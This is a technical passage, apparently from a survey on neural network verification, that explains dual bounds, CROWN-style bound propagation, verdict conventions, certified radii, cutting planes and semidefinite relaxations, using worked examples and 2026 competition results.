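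ZonoDual therefore groups the neurons in each layer into pairs and projects the zonotope onto the plane of each pair. The minimum over the resulting polygon must be at a corner, at a point where the boundary crosses an axis, or at the origin. A GPU can check these candidates quickly enough to repeat the calculation at every step of the ascent. Once it has good multipliers, the method merges some pairs into larger groups and evaluates the dual a final time with a mixed-integer solver. It can stop the solver early and use its lower bound.

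For any fixed multipliers, the bound is at least as tight as the one from boxes. On networks trained on handwritten digits and small colour images, ZonoDual produced tighter bounds than the linear program in less time. The idea works better on the small network than it does in general, because there the diamond contains exactly the reachable pairs and the joint piece is the entire verification problem. In deeper layers, the zonotope also contains unreachable points, and grouping by pairs ignores dependence between neurons in different pairs.

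### Lagrangian decomposition

In a deep network, the dual of Dvijotham and colleagues has two multipliers for each neuron outside the last hidden layer. Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, need only one. They make two copies of each pre-activation, one as the result of a linear layer and one as the input to the ReLU, and attach a multiplier ρ to the equation that makes the copies equal. Each piece of the problem then contains one layer's triangles together with the linear layer that follows. For a single neuron this leaves the minimum of

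ρz − a·h

over its triangle, where a is the neuron's entry in Wₖ₊₁ᵀρₖ₊₁.

The older dual gives the same value if μ = ρ and λ = a. For any other λ, it splits the expression into ρz − λh and (λ − a)h and minimises each part separately. The sum of the separate minima is never greater than the joint minimum, so the older dual's bound is the same or lower. For a neuron with l = −2, u = 2, ρ = 0.5 and a = 1, the joint minimum is −1, but with λ = 0 the separate minima are −1 and −2, which sum to −3.

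Both duals have the same best value, the root relaxation's minimum, so the gain is in speed. In *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, a longer version of the work, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) describe their dual as a search over a smaller set of multipliers that still contains the optimum. They maximise it by supergradient ascent or by a proximal method, which solves a series of smoother problems and has a formula for the best step size.

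Both solvers use operations similar to a network's forward and backward passes, so they run well on GPUs and can exploit the structure of convolutional layers. De Palma and colleagues could solve several hundred linear programs at once on one GPU. This makes it faster to compute l and u and to bound the many subproblems that branching creates. Bunel and colleagues report bounds comparable to those of an off-the-shelf solver in a fraction of the time.

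### CROWN: multipliers from one backward pass

CROWN, published in 2018, computes a bound without any ascent, and most descriptions of it do not mention multipliers. It places each unstable ReLU between two lines. The upper line is the sloping side of the triangle, with slope u/(u − l). The lower line is αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1 because max(0, z) ≥ αz for all such α.

The calculation starts from the margin, written as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. CROWN replaces each output that has a negative weight with its upper line, and each output that has a positive weight with its lower line. The result is a linear function of the pre-activations, and therefore of the previous layer's outputs, so CROWN can repeat the step until it reaches the input. This backward substitution is what the term bound propagation refers to here. For the small network,

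f ≥ 2.5 − (z₁/2 + 1) − (z₂/2 + 1) = 0.5 − x₁ ≥ −0.5

Salman and colleagues show that this procedure amounts to evaluating the dual at one particular point. The backward pass sets each neuron's multipliers by the rule

μ = λ·u/(u − l) if λ is positive

μ = λ·α if λ is negative

and obtains the previous layer's λ by multiplying the vector of μ values by Wᵀ. In the small network λ = 1 and u/(u − l) = 1/2 for both neurons, so μ = 0.5. This is the value of t at which the dual peaks, and CROWN finds it in one pass. In most networks the rule gives a point below the optimum, but weak duality still makes the bound valid.

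The rule uses only one of a neuron's two lines at a time. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) derives this from the conditions for an optimal solution. The upper and lower constraints on a neuron cannot both be tight except at the ends of the neuron's range, where the two sides of the triangle meet, so elsewhere at most one of their multipliers is non-zero.

CROWN also needs l and u for the hidden layers, which it can compute by starting the same backward substitution from each layer in turn. The number of layer-by-layer steps therefore grows with the square of the depth, but the method never calls a linear-programming solver, and it scales to large networks.

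### α-CROWN: choosing the slopes

The slope α has no effect in the small network, because both outputs have negative weights and only the upper lines matter. To see its effect, take a network with one input x in [−1, 1] and

h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(x + 1)

f = h₁ − h₂/2 + 1

The second neuron is always active, so f = ReLU(x) − x/2 + 0.5, whose true minimum is 0.5, at x = 0. The first neuron is unstable and has a positive weight. Replacing it with αx gives

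f ≥ (α − 0.5)x + 0.5 ≥ 0.5 − |α − 0.5|

The usual rule in CROWN sets α to 0 or 1, whichever leaves less area between the line and the ReLU. Here the areas are equal, and either choice gives a bound of 0, which does not prove the margin is above zero. Setting α = 0.5 gives a bound of 0.5, which proves the property.

α-CROWN finds such slopes by projected gradient ascent. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe the procedure. A first CROWN pass supplies the starting slopes. At each step the program runs the backward pass again, computes how the bound changes with each α, adjusts the slopes, and moves any that leave the range from 0 to 1 back to its nearest end. Only unstable neurons have a slope to adjust. The derivatives come from the same software that computes them in training, which is one reason the method suits GPUs.

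Unlike the duals above, this maximisation is not concave, because slopes in different layers multiply one another. The ascent may therefore stop at a local maximum. But it starts from CROWN's bound, whereas an ascent from zero multipliers starts from a bound little better than interval arithmetic gives. Bunel and colleagues similarly start their solvers from multipliers that reproduce the bound of an earlier propagation method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so α-CROWN too can stop at any time.

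With l and u fixed, the α-CROWN bound cannot exceed the root bound, because each choice of slopes is a choice of multipliers. But a verifier can also adjust the slopes used to compute l and u. This narrows the triangles, so the final bound can exceed the root bound for the original l and u. Even then, the final bound cannot exceed the root bound obtained when linear programs supply l and u at every layer.

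### Which methods are in use in 2026

Bound propagation with tuned slopes is now the standard choice. α,β-CROWN, which Ladner and colleagues list as the winner of the 2026 competition, tunes the slopes for the hidden layers and the output together. The β in its name refers to multipliers for the constraints that branching adds. Vibecheck, which came second, also optimises slopes in the style of α-CROWN, and it uses zonotopes and mixed-integer solving as well. According to LeCates and Wu, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, uses the same Python library for α-CROWN as the winner. Their program, Luna, is the first C++ implementation, and it produced comparable or tighter bounds in less total time on the 2025 competition problems it supports.

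None of the entrants mention Lagrangian decomposition in their descriptions. Direct ascent on multipliers is still used for more specialised tasks. Clip-and-Verify, which its developers describe as part of α,β-CROWN, uses it to tighten l and u when extra linear constraints on the input are available. Zhou and colleagues solve the dual exactly when there is one constraint, and therefore one multiplier, and optimise one multiplier at a time when there are several. A linear-programming solver was hundreds of times slower on the same task, even when limited to ten iterations.

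SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier entered in the competition, shows roughly how far these bounds go without branching. It searches for a counterexample with PGD, then tries CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if all three fail. In the main track it proved 544 properties and the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982, but SuperSimple took part in only 17 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN in 24.

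## Reading the sign of the bound: proved, refuted or undecided

A verifier can finish with two numbers, its best lower bound L and the smallest margin U that an attack has found at an actual input. The true minimum margin is at least L and at most U. The property is therefore proved if L is above zero, refuted if U is below zero, and undecided otherwise.

### Three verdicts

The possible verdicts are therefore proved, refuted and undecided, which competition tools report as "unsat", "sat" and "unknown". The first two labels can look reversed because, as Ladner and colleagues explain, each query describes a counterexample. "Unsat" means that no input fits that description, so the property holds.

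If the result is undecided, a complete verifier splits the problem into cases and keeps running the attack and computing bounds (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*).

A correct L cannot exceed a correct U, so if one tool proves a property and another refutes it, at least one of them is wrong. The competition puts the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation, since the organisers can easily check its claim by running the network on the counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150 and "unknown" scores zero, so guessing scores better on average than answering "unknown" only if the guess is right more than 15 times in 16.

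One entrant, SobolBox, guesses "unsat" from samples. It samples the input set, searches near the most extreme outputs, and answers "unsat" if none of the outputs it finds violates the property. This treats a positive U as if it were a positive L. SobolBox's developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. The tool gave 204 such answers that counted as correct in the main track, and the organisers marked only two of its answers as wrong or lacking a counterexample. However, a false "unsat" would go unnoticed if no other tool found a counterexample.

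### When the bound is exactly zero

Papers disagree about whether a smallest margin of exactly zero, a tie, counts as a failure. Salman and colleagues require the minimum to be strictly positive, and *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* treats any output of zero or less as a counterexample. Zhou and colleagues, in their work on cuts inferred from branching, accept a lower bound of zero as a proof. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, and Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, also accept zero. Both maximise the violation, so they write the condition as "at most zero".

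In the competition, the query determines whether a tie counts as a counterexample. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the new version of the query language and gives a sample query whose solutions are inputs where the first output is less than or equal to the second. A tie satisfies this query, so it is a counterexample. Replacing the inequality with a strict one would permit ties.

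Under the strict convention used here, U = 0 refutes the property and L = 0 leaves it undecided. The second case occurred with the one-input network used earlier to illustrate slopes, where CROWN's usual slopes gave a lower bound of exactly 0 although the true minimum was 0.5. Zhou and colleagues' rule would correctly accept that bound as proof that the margin is never negative. On trained networks, a computed bound is rarely exactly zero, and rounding errors matter more than the choice of convention.

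### How large the margin has to be

Replace the constant 2.5 in the small network by c:

f = c − h₁ − h₂

The sum h₁ + h₂ has a maximum of 2 in the real network and 3 in the root relaxation, so the true minimum is c − 2 and the root bound is c − 3. Three values of c give three different verdicts, provided the attack finds an input with x₁ = 1.

| c | True minimum | L (root bound) | U (attack) | Verdict |
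|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | proved |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | undecided |
| 1.8 | −0.2 | −1.2 | −0.2 | refuted |

The lower bound is negative in both of the last two rows, so only the result of the attack distinguishes them. If PGD starts at (−0.5, 0) when c = 1.8, it stays there and returns U = 1.8, so the verdict is "undecided" even though the property is false.

The property is true for every c above 2, but the relaxation certifies it only for c above 3. In between lies the zero-crossing problem: the true minimum is above zero and the bound is not. The general condition follows from the definition of the relaxation gap:

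L = true minimum − relaxation gap

so L > 0 exactly when the true minimum exceeds the relaxation gap. Here the gap is 1 for every c, because changing the constant moves the true minimum and the bound by the same amount. Interval arithmetic has a gap of 2 on this network and certifies the property only for c above 4.

The gap is unknown because the true minimum is unknown, but it is at most U − L, which the verifier can compute. If U − L is small and L is negative, the true minimum is close to zero or below it, so even a perfect bound would leave little or no margin.

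For a classifier, the gap differs between rival classes. With 200 classes, and so 199 rivals, a verifier can obtain 198 positive bounds and still have to answer "unknown" because the remaining bound is not positive.

### What a negative bound does not show

A negative L is not a counterexample, because the relaxation's enlarged set of outputs can overlap the unsafe region even when every real output is safe (Anderson, Ma and colleagues).

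However, the relaxed solution contains a real input, and running the network on it takes very little compute. With c = 1.8, the relaxed program still reaches its minimum at (1, 0), and the real margin there is −0.2, which refutes the property.

L also does not give a probability of failure. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over the box. With c = 1.8, the margin is negative on 5.25% of the box, and the root bound is −1.2. With c = 2.5, the interval bound is lower, at −1.5, even though the margin is never negative. Estimating how often a network fails requires a probability distribution over inputs and different methods, such as those in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024). The exception is a positive L, which means that no input in the box violates the property, so the probability of a violation is zero for any distribution over the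 box.

Negative bounds also do not rank networks. Compare the small network at c = 2.5 with the linear function

g = 0.8 − x₁

on the same box. Since g has no ReLUs, its relaxation is exact, and its bound of −0.2 is also its true minimum. It has a better bound than the small network's −0.5, but g violates the property at x₁ = 1 and the small network never does. Scale is a further problem. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten changes none of its predictions, but it makes every margin and every bound ten times as large.

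### What a negative bound is good for

L limits how bad a violation can be, since no input in the box has a margin below L. This limit matters little for a class label, because a margin of −0.1 gives the wrong answer just as −10 does, but it matters more when the margin is a physical quantity. In the competition's power-grid benchmark, a network predicts settings for a grid, and some of the grid's constraints are hard to satisfy exactly, so the property to verify is that the worst violation stays within a tolerance τ. A bound of L > −τ proves this, which is equivalent to adding τ to the margin and requiring a positive bound.

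After a complete verifier splits the problem into cases, it can also use L to drop each case with a positive bound and split the others again. The relaxed solution helps it choose which neuron to split on, since a fractional indicator means the relaxation has left that neuron between active and inactive.

### Certified radius

A verifier that can't prove a property for one box may be able to prove it for a smaller one. A certified radius is a value of ε for which a verifier has proved the property. It is at most the true robustness radius, beyond which counterexamples exist.

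Verifiers generally answer for one ε at a time, as *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) notes, so the usual way to find a large certified radius is a binary search. For the small network with c = 2.5 and a box of radius ε around (0, 0), every range scales with ε:

true minimum = 2.5 − 2ε

root bound = 2.5 − 3ε

interval bound = 2.5 − 4ε

A binary search for ε between 0 and 2 starts at ε = 1, where the root bound is −0.5 and certification fails. Certification then succeeds at 0.5 and 0.75, fails at 0.875 and succeeds at 0.8125. Further steps approach 0.833, where the root bound reaches zero. Interval bounds can certify only radii below 0.625. The true robustness radius is 1.25, where the first tie appears.

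*Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) reports that the search approaches the exact radius with a complete verifier but underestimates it with an incomplete one. The underestimate occurs because each "unknown" moves the search towards smaller boxes, whether or not a counterexample exists. Some methods estimate the radius directly. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2022) gives the CLEVER score as an example and points out that such an estimate is not a certificate.

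Binary search assumes that if a proof succeeds at one radius, it will also succeed at every smaller one. A property that holds at one radius does hold at every smaller one, because the smaller box lies inside the larger. But when fixed rules choose the slopes, a proof can succeed at one radius and fail at a smaller one, because a change in ε can switch a neuron's slope from 0 to 1 and move the bound in either direction. The search may then miss a larger radius that it could have certified, but the property is still proved at the radius it returns.

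The search also repeats much of its work. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reduces this repetition by saving the combinations of active and inactive neurons that a verifier has ruled out on one box. Those combinations remain impossible on any smaller box inside it, so later runs can skip them. The method made verification up to 1.9 times faster across three tasks, including this search.

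### Stopping as soon as the bound passes zero

Since any valid lower bound L above zero proves the property, a verifier need not finish maximising the dual. In the small network with c = 3.2, the dual value is −0.8 + 2t for multipliers t up to 0.5. At t = 0.45 it is 0.1, so the ascent can stop there, before reaching the root bound of 0.2.

Branch and bound can use the same shortcut. To find the minimum, a general-purpose version compares each case's lower bound with the smallest value found so far. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* sets that value to zero at the start, so the search discards any case as soon as its lower bound is positive, even if the case might contain the minimum.

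The final bound in a verifier's log may be a poor measure of how safely a property holds. A value of 0.001 can mean that the true minimum is barely above zero, or only that the verifier stopped as soon as its bound became positive.

Stopping early can also make sense when the current relaxation cannot prove the property. When c = 2.5, the relaxed solution at (1, 0) has the value −0.5, so the minimum of the root relaxation is at most −0.5. Once a verifier has found a relaxed solution with a negative value, it may as well tighten the relaxation or branch, because no choice of multipliers for the same relaxation can prove the property.

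### How often the gap mattered: an experiment from 2019

Salman and colleagues tested whether solving relaxations better would be enough to make them decisive. They computed the tightest bound possible with relaxations that treat one neuron at a time, solving linear programs first for l and u at every hidden neuron and then for the margins. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes.

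Their main measure was robust error, the share of test images for which the box contains a misclassified input. Attacks give a lower bound on it, because each counterexample proves one failure, and verifiers give an upper bound, because each proof rules one out. For comparison, the researchers also ran the exact mixed-integer search of Tjeng and colleagues with a one-hour limit.

The table gives results on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, for small networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Adversarial training means training on inputs found by PGD. The last column gives the share of images that neither the relaxation nor the attack decides, which is the difference between their two figures.

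| Training | ε | Robust error: attack, at least | Exact search, at most | Best relaxation, at most | Undecided by attack and relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 45.33% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.17% | 5.78% | 10.04% | 5.87% |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | 6.06% | 11.38% | 23.29% | 17.23% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 45.73% |
| Against the relaxation | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 3.85% |

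For the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, the relaxation certified only 38.41% of the images, while the exact search certified 65.63%. So for at least 27% of the test images, the property was true but the best bound of this kind was not positive, which is the zero-crossing problem. A dual method with fixed multipliers, which needs much less computation, gave an upper bound of 71.34% on the robust error. Solving the relaxation exactly improved on this by about ten percentage points but still left nearly half the images undecided. The exact search found a few more counterexamples than PGD, which raised the lower bound on the robust error to 16.25%, and left about 18% of the images undecided when time ran out.

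The network in the last row was trained to make a relaxed bound positive, and the exact search finished on every image, so 14.45% is the true robust error. The relaxation gives 17.24%, less than three points higher. Judged by attacks alone, the two networks at ε = 0.1 look similar, with errors of 15.86% and 13.39%. The relaxation gives 61.59% and 17.24%, and most of that difference comes from how tight the relaxation is on each network.

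The researchers also compared certified radii with the smallest distance at which PGD found a counterexample, using ten images from each of two datasets. On MNIST, that distance was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained against the relaxation. A ratio above 1 can come from a loose relaxation, from PGD missing the nearest counterexample, or from both, and ten images per dataset is a small sample.

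Salman and colleagues concluded that solving the same relaxation faster or more exactly would not close the gap, though they noted that training could still produce networks on which the relaxation is accurate. The figures do not reflect what verifiers can do in 2026, since current tools also use tighter relaxations and branching on GPUs.

### Reporting the undecided share

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of test inputs for which complete verification proves the network robust. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on robust accuracy, the share for which the property is true, and it depends on the network, the verifier and the time allowed. The adversarially trained network above has a certified accuracy of 38% or 66%, depending on the verification method.

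The undecided share turns this single number into a range. Ladner and colleagues give the figures needed to calculate the range for two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with ε = 2/255. α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 images.

| | CNN-7 | Wide CNN-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 66.04% | 60.28% |
| Refuted, including images misclassified from the start | 27.38% | 25.39% |
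| Undecided | 6.58% | 14.33% |
| Range for robust accuracy | 66.04% to 72.62% | 60.28% to 74.61% |

The narrower network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but the ranges overlap, so the wider network may be more robust. Counting the undecided images as failures would hide this possibility. Excluding them from the total would be worse, because a verifier could then score higher by leaving hard images undecided.

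It also helps to say why cases are undecided. A case that timed out may be decided with more time or a faster machine, but if an incomplete method has finished with a negative bound, that bound will not change unless the method does. The competition's scoring treats timeouts, crashes and "unknown" alike.

Proofs and refutations need separate counts too. In the main track of the 2026 competition, ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, settled 1,558 problems and SuperSimple settled 1,551, but ACT proved 799 properties and SuperSimple only 544. Both found counterexamples for the rest.

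The shares of problems proved, refuted and left undecided apply only to the set on which they were measured. The competition's vision transformer benchmark excludes images for which PGD found a counterexample and those that a CROWN-like method could easily verify. A verifier that decides half of the remaining, harder cases would decide a larger share of the original test set.

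## Tightening the bound before branching

When the root bound is negative and no attack has found a counterexample, a verifier can split the problem into cases or first try a tighter relaxation. The tighter relaxation may prove the property without splitting, or at least reduce the number of cases, but each bound usually takes longer to compute. How best to tighten the relaxation depends on the source of the gap. The pre-activation bounds l and u may be too wide, or the triangle relaxations may lose too much by treating each neuron separately.

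### Better pre-activation bounds

Better l and u cannot help the small network, where they are already exact. They matter once we add the second-layer neuron z₃ from the earlier example and a new margin f:

z₃ = h₁ + h₂ − 1

h₃ = ReLU(z₃)

f = 1.5 − h₃

The true minimum is 0.5. The three upper bounds on z₃ found earlier lead to three different root bounds.

| Method for u | u | Largest relaxed h₃ | Root bound |
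|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 3 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| Linear program | 2 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Mixed-integer program | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Optimisation-based bound tightening solves two problems per neuron, one for l and one for u. With relaxed indicators, it is the layer-by-layer linear programming described earlier. With binary indicators, it gives exact bounds if the solver finishes. Here, solving the program for u already amounts to solving the verification problem. In a deeper network, each program covers only the layers before its neuron, but it still becomes intractable as the number of those layers grows.

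*Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues, 2024) limits this growth with a window that moves through the network. Each program contains only the last few layers before its neuron and takes the bounds at the start of the window from earlier rounds. The solver stops once it has determined the neuron's sign, or after 30 seconds. Stopping early is safe if the verifier uses the bound the solver has proved.

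They tested the method on digit classifiers from the verification competition, with an average of 756 ReLUs. After computing l and u, they gave each of 85 problems to a mixed-integer solver, with a total limit of 20 minutes.

| Source of l and u | Unstable neurons | Average u − l | Average root bound | Problems decided | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 634 | 2,028 | −25,232 | 37 | 712 s |
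| CROWN | 302 | 96 | −1,169 | 62 | 349 s |
| α-CROWN | 269 | 54 | −578 | 61 | 346 s |
| Mixed-integer, all earlier layers | 102 | 12.9 | −0.64 | 79 | 202 s |
| Mixed-integer, moving window | 102 | 12.4 | −24.8 | 80 | 155 s |

The study reports only average root bounds, all negative, so it does not show how many problems moved above zero. Even with an average of −0.64, many individual bounds could be positive if a few were very negative. The averages also don't explain why the moving window gives slightly narrower ranges but a worse root bound.

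The table does show that l and u account for most of the distance from zero on these networks. Every row uses the same triangle relaxation, yet the average root bound differs by a factor of almost 40,000 between the first row and the fourth.

Computing the better bounds with the moving window took about 90 seconds per problem on 512 processor threads, while α-CROWN took 5 seconds on a GPU. The fast methods therefore decided more problems when the time limit was short. Window length also matters. On one hard problem, a window of two layers stabilised no neurons in the third and fourth ReLU layers, while a window of three stabilised almost as many as the full program.

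### Using a neuron's separate inputs

The original small network needs a different fix. Its relaxation omits the fact that h₁ + h₂ is at most 2. Adding that inequality to the linear program raises the root bound from −0.5 to 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, which proves the property. Such inequalities are hard to find without first solving the verification problem.

One way is the single-neuron formulation by Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, which uses the neuron's separate inputs. Let a neuron have pre-activation z = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, and let pᵢ and qᵢ be the smallest and largest values of wᵢxᵢ. Start with b·d, and for each input add either

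wᵢxᵢ − pᵢ(1 − d)

or

qᵢ·d

The total is an upper bound on h, whichever term we choose for each input. If the neuron is active, d = 1 and the two terms are wᵢxᵢ and qᵢ, so the total is at least z. If it is inactive, d = 0 and both terms are zero or more, so the total is at least 0.

A neuron with n inputs has 2ⁿ of these inequalities, too many to write down. But De Palma and colleagues explain that a verifier can find the one that any relaxed solution violates most in time proportional to n, by taking the smaller of the two terms for each input.

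In the small network, the relaxed solution at (1, 0) has d₁ = 0.75 and h₁ = 1.5. For the first input, the terms are 1.25 and 0.75. For the second, they are 0.25 and 0.75. The smaller terms add up to 1, so the relaxed h₁ is too large by 0.5. Written out, the violated inequality is

h₁ ≤ d₁ + x₂ + (1 − d₁) = 1 + x₂

The same calculation for the second neuron gives h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding the two bounds gives the missing inequality, h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2.

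A linear-programming solver can repeat this cycle, adding violated inequalities and solving again. De Palma and colleagues instead work in the dual, where each inequality has a multiplier. Their first algorithm keeps a small active set of multipliers and extends it as the ascent proceeds, and their second uses memory that grows only linearly with the size of the network. Both run on GPUs and gave better bounds than off-the-shelf solvers in about a tenth of the time. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues also developed efficient algorithms for this relaxation, without branching.

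The formulation also needs the triangle's l and u, because without them it can give a worse bound than the triangle alone. It treats a neuron's inputs as independent, which is correct for the input box but loses information in later layers, where the inputs are outputs of earlier neurons and depend on one another.

### Constraints on several neurons

Multi-neuron relaxations, such as k-ReLU and its successor PRIMA, address this dependence by adding inequalities that jointly constrain all the pre-activations and outputs of a small group of neurons in the same layer.

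To see what a group adds, write the upper sides of the small network's two triangles as

h₁ − z₁/2 ≤ 1

h₂ − z₂/2 ≤ 1

Separately, these limit the sum of the left-hand sides to 2. Now check that sum under each pattern of activity. It equals x₁ if both neurons are active, x₂ if only the first is, −x₂ if only the second is, and −x₁ if neither is. It is therefore at most 1, which gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 1 ≤ 2

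The gain comes from the dependence between z₁ and z₂. If they could vary independently over their ranges, the two triangles together would already be the tightest convex relaxation of the pair.

Groups have to stay small because the number of patterns doubles with each neuron. Relaxations of this kind are also provably incomplete, and they can take longer than branching with looser bounds. Liao and colleagues collected results for CNN-B-Adv, an adversarially trained image classifier with 16,634 ReLUs, tested on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255. PRIMA left 27% of images undecided after an average of 344 seconds, while α,β-CROWN, which branches, left 18.5% undecided after 32 seconds.

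*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) reduces the computation by treating only two or three neurons jointly. The method first runs ordinary bound propagation. It then picks the neurons whose activity patterns seem to affect the output most, using a score adapted from branching. For each inequality, it computes a bound under every pattern and keeps the weakest, as in the calculation above. Finally, linear programs use the new inequalities to tighten the bounds on all neurons. In a worked example with a group of two neurons, eight inequalities raise the lower bound on the output from −0.15 to 0.1.

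They added the method to the verifier Marabou as a single step before branching. With a limit of just under four hours per problem, Marabou solved 301 of 344 problems, compared with 202 without the step. A version that generated constraints for nearly all neurons solved only 94, because most of its runs ran out of time. One network, with eight layers of 100 neurons, accounted for 65 of the 99 additional problems, while another showed no gain. On dozens of easy problems, the extra step only made Marabou slower.

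### Cuts as additional multipliers

All these inequalities are cuts. A linear-programming solver can include any cut, but the original CROWN cannot handle them. Zhang and colleagues extended bound propagation to do so in GCP-CROWN. A cut can involve pre-activations, outputs and indicators from any layers, and the method attaches one multiplier β ≥ 0 to each.

For the small network and the cut h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, the objective becomes

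2.5 − h₁ − h₂ + β(h₁ + h₂ − 2)

By weak duality, the minimum is still a valid lower bound. For β between 0 and 1, the weight on h₁ + h₂ is −(1 − β). CROWN's upper lines limit that sum to 3, so the bound is

2.5 − 2β − 3(1 − β) = −0.5 + β

The bound passes zero at β = 0.5 and reaches the true minimum at β = 1. For larger β, the weight on h₁ + h₂ is positive, so the minimum occurs at the smallest sum, 0, and the bound falls as 2.5 − 2β.

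In a deep network, the backward pass adds each cut's coefficients, multiplied by β, when it reaches the layer they apply to. A coefficient on an indicator changes the slope the pass uses for that neuron. Gradient ascent can then tune the β values together with the slopes α.

The cuts come from a commercial mixed-integer solver with branching turned off. The solver runs on CPUs while bound propagation and branching run on a GPU, and the verifier adds cuts as the solver produces them. Because the cuts hold for the whole input set, they also hold in every subproblem that branching creates.

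On an early competition benchmark with 100 properties for each of three CIFAR-10 networks, GCP-CROWN decided every property, taking under five seconds on average. For one of the networks, cuts reduced the average number of branches from about 208,000 to 2,600 and the average time from 118 seconds to 4. The 118-second average includes the 3% of problems that ran for the full hour without an answer. Cuts helped much less on CNN-B-Adv, where verified accuracy rose from 46.5% to 48.5% and the time per image rose from 32 to 58 seconds.

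BICCOS learns cuts from cases that branching has already solved. It does not depend on such a solver, which can be too slow on large networks.

### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite relaxations capture dependence between neurons without a search for individual cuts. They start from another exact description of the ReLU, which *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) writes as

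h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h(h − z) = 0

The input box also becomes a set of quadratic constraints, such as x₁² ≤ 1. The relaxation replaces every product of two variables with a new variable and collects the new variables in a matrix. In an actual run of the network, each entry equals the product it stands for. The relaxation replaces these equalities with the weaker requirement that the matrix be positive semidefinite. This implies that the relaxed value of a squared sum is at least the square of the relaxed sum.

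For the small network, let S = h₁ + h₂ and D = h₁ − h₂. Adding the two neurons' product equations and rearranging gives

(S − x₁)² + (D − x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² ≤ 2

Hence S − x₁ is at most √2, and S is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The condition on squares makes the argument hold for the relaxed values too. The bound is 2.5 − 2.41 = 0.09, which proves the property but is below the true minimum of 0.5.

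The matrix in a semidefinite relaxation has an entry for every pair of neurons, and standard solvers take time that grows with the cube of the number of neurons. For box-shaped input sets, that much computation is hard to justify on networks of realistic size. On CNN-B-Adv, the semidefinite verifier SDP-FO took more than 25 hours per image and verified 32.8% of images, while branching with bound propagation took 32 seconds per image and verified 46.5%.

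The case for semidefinite methods is stronger when the input set is a ball. A ball of radius ρ limits the ℓ₂ norm of the change (the square root of the sum of squared changes over all coordinates) to at most ρ. Ordinary bound propagation builds its lines for the smallest box around the ball, and in n dimensions the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, keep the slopes from bound propagation but use a semidefinite relaxation to compute a better constant term. They illustrate it with −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on a ball of radius 1 around the origin. Bound propagation gives the linear lower bound

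−x₁/2 − x₂/2 − 1

and SDP-CROWN replaces the last term with −0.707. Over the ball, the smallest value of the linear part is also −0.707. If the margin is this function plus 1.6, the lower bound therefore rises from −0.107 to 0.186, which is the true minimum. A formula gives the new constant, with one additional parameter per layer, so the method needs no semidefinite solver at run time.

The largest network in the SDP-CROWN tests had about 65,000 neurons. SDP-CROWN verified 63.5% of images in 73 seconds each, while α-CROWN verified 2.5% and GCP-CROWN 6%. Attacks showed that no verifier could exceed 72.5%. But the researchers had trained all the networks to limit how fast their outputs can change, and multiplying the per-layer limits on that rate verified 47.5% in about a second. On the smallest network, SDP-CROWN verified only 32.5%, less than GCP-CROWN's 41%. A full semidefinite relaxation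 verified 53% there, one point below the upper bound from attacks, but took about 18 minutes per image.

*(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) studies a tighter version of the semidefinite relaxation for box inputs, the doubly non-negative relaxation, which also requires the relaxed product of any two non-negative variables to be non-negative. The paper plots the outputs allowed for the same pair of neurons as in the small network, and the region is strictly smaller than under the standard relaxation. On random networks with two inputs, the doubly non-negative relaxation was exact in all but two instances.

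The semidefinite program is faster to solve when its matrix is written as the product of a two-column matrix and its transpose. This makes the problem non-convex, so a solver may stop at a local minimum, and its value can't be used as a lower bound until a separate calculation certifies that it is the global minimum. For now, that calculation is a semidefinite program as large as the original, so the full proof is not yet faster. It is unknown whether the relaxation stays as tight on large, trained networks.

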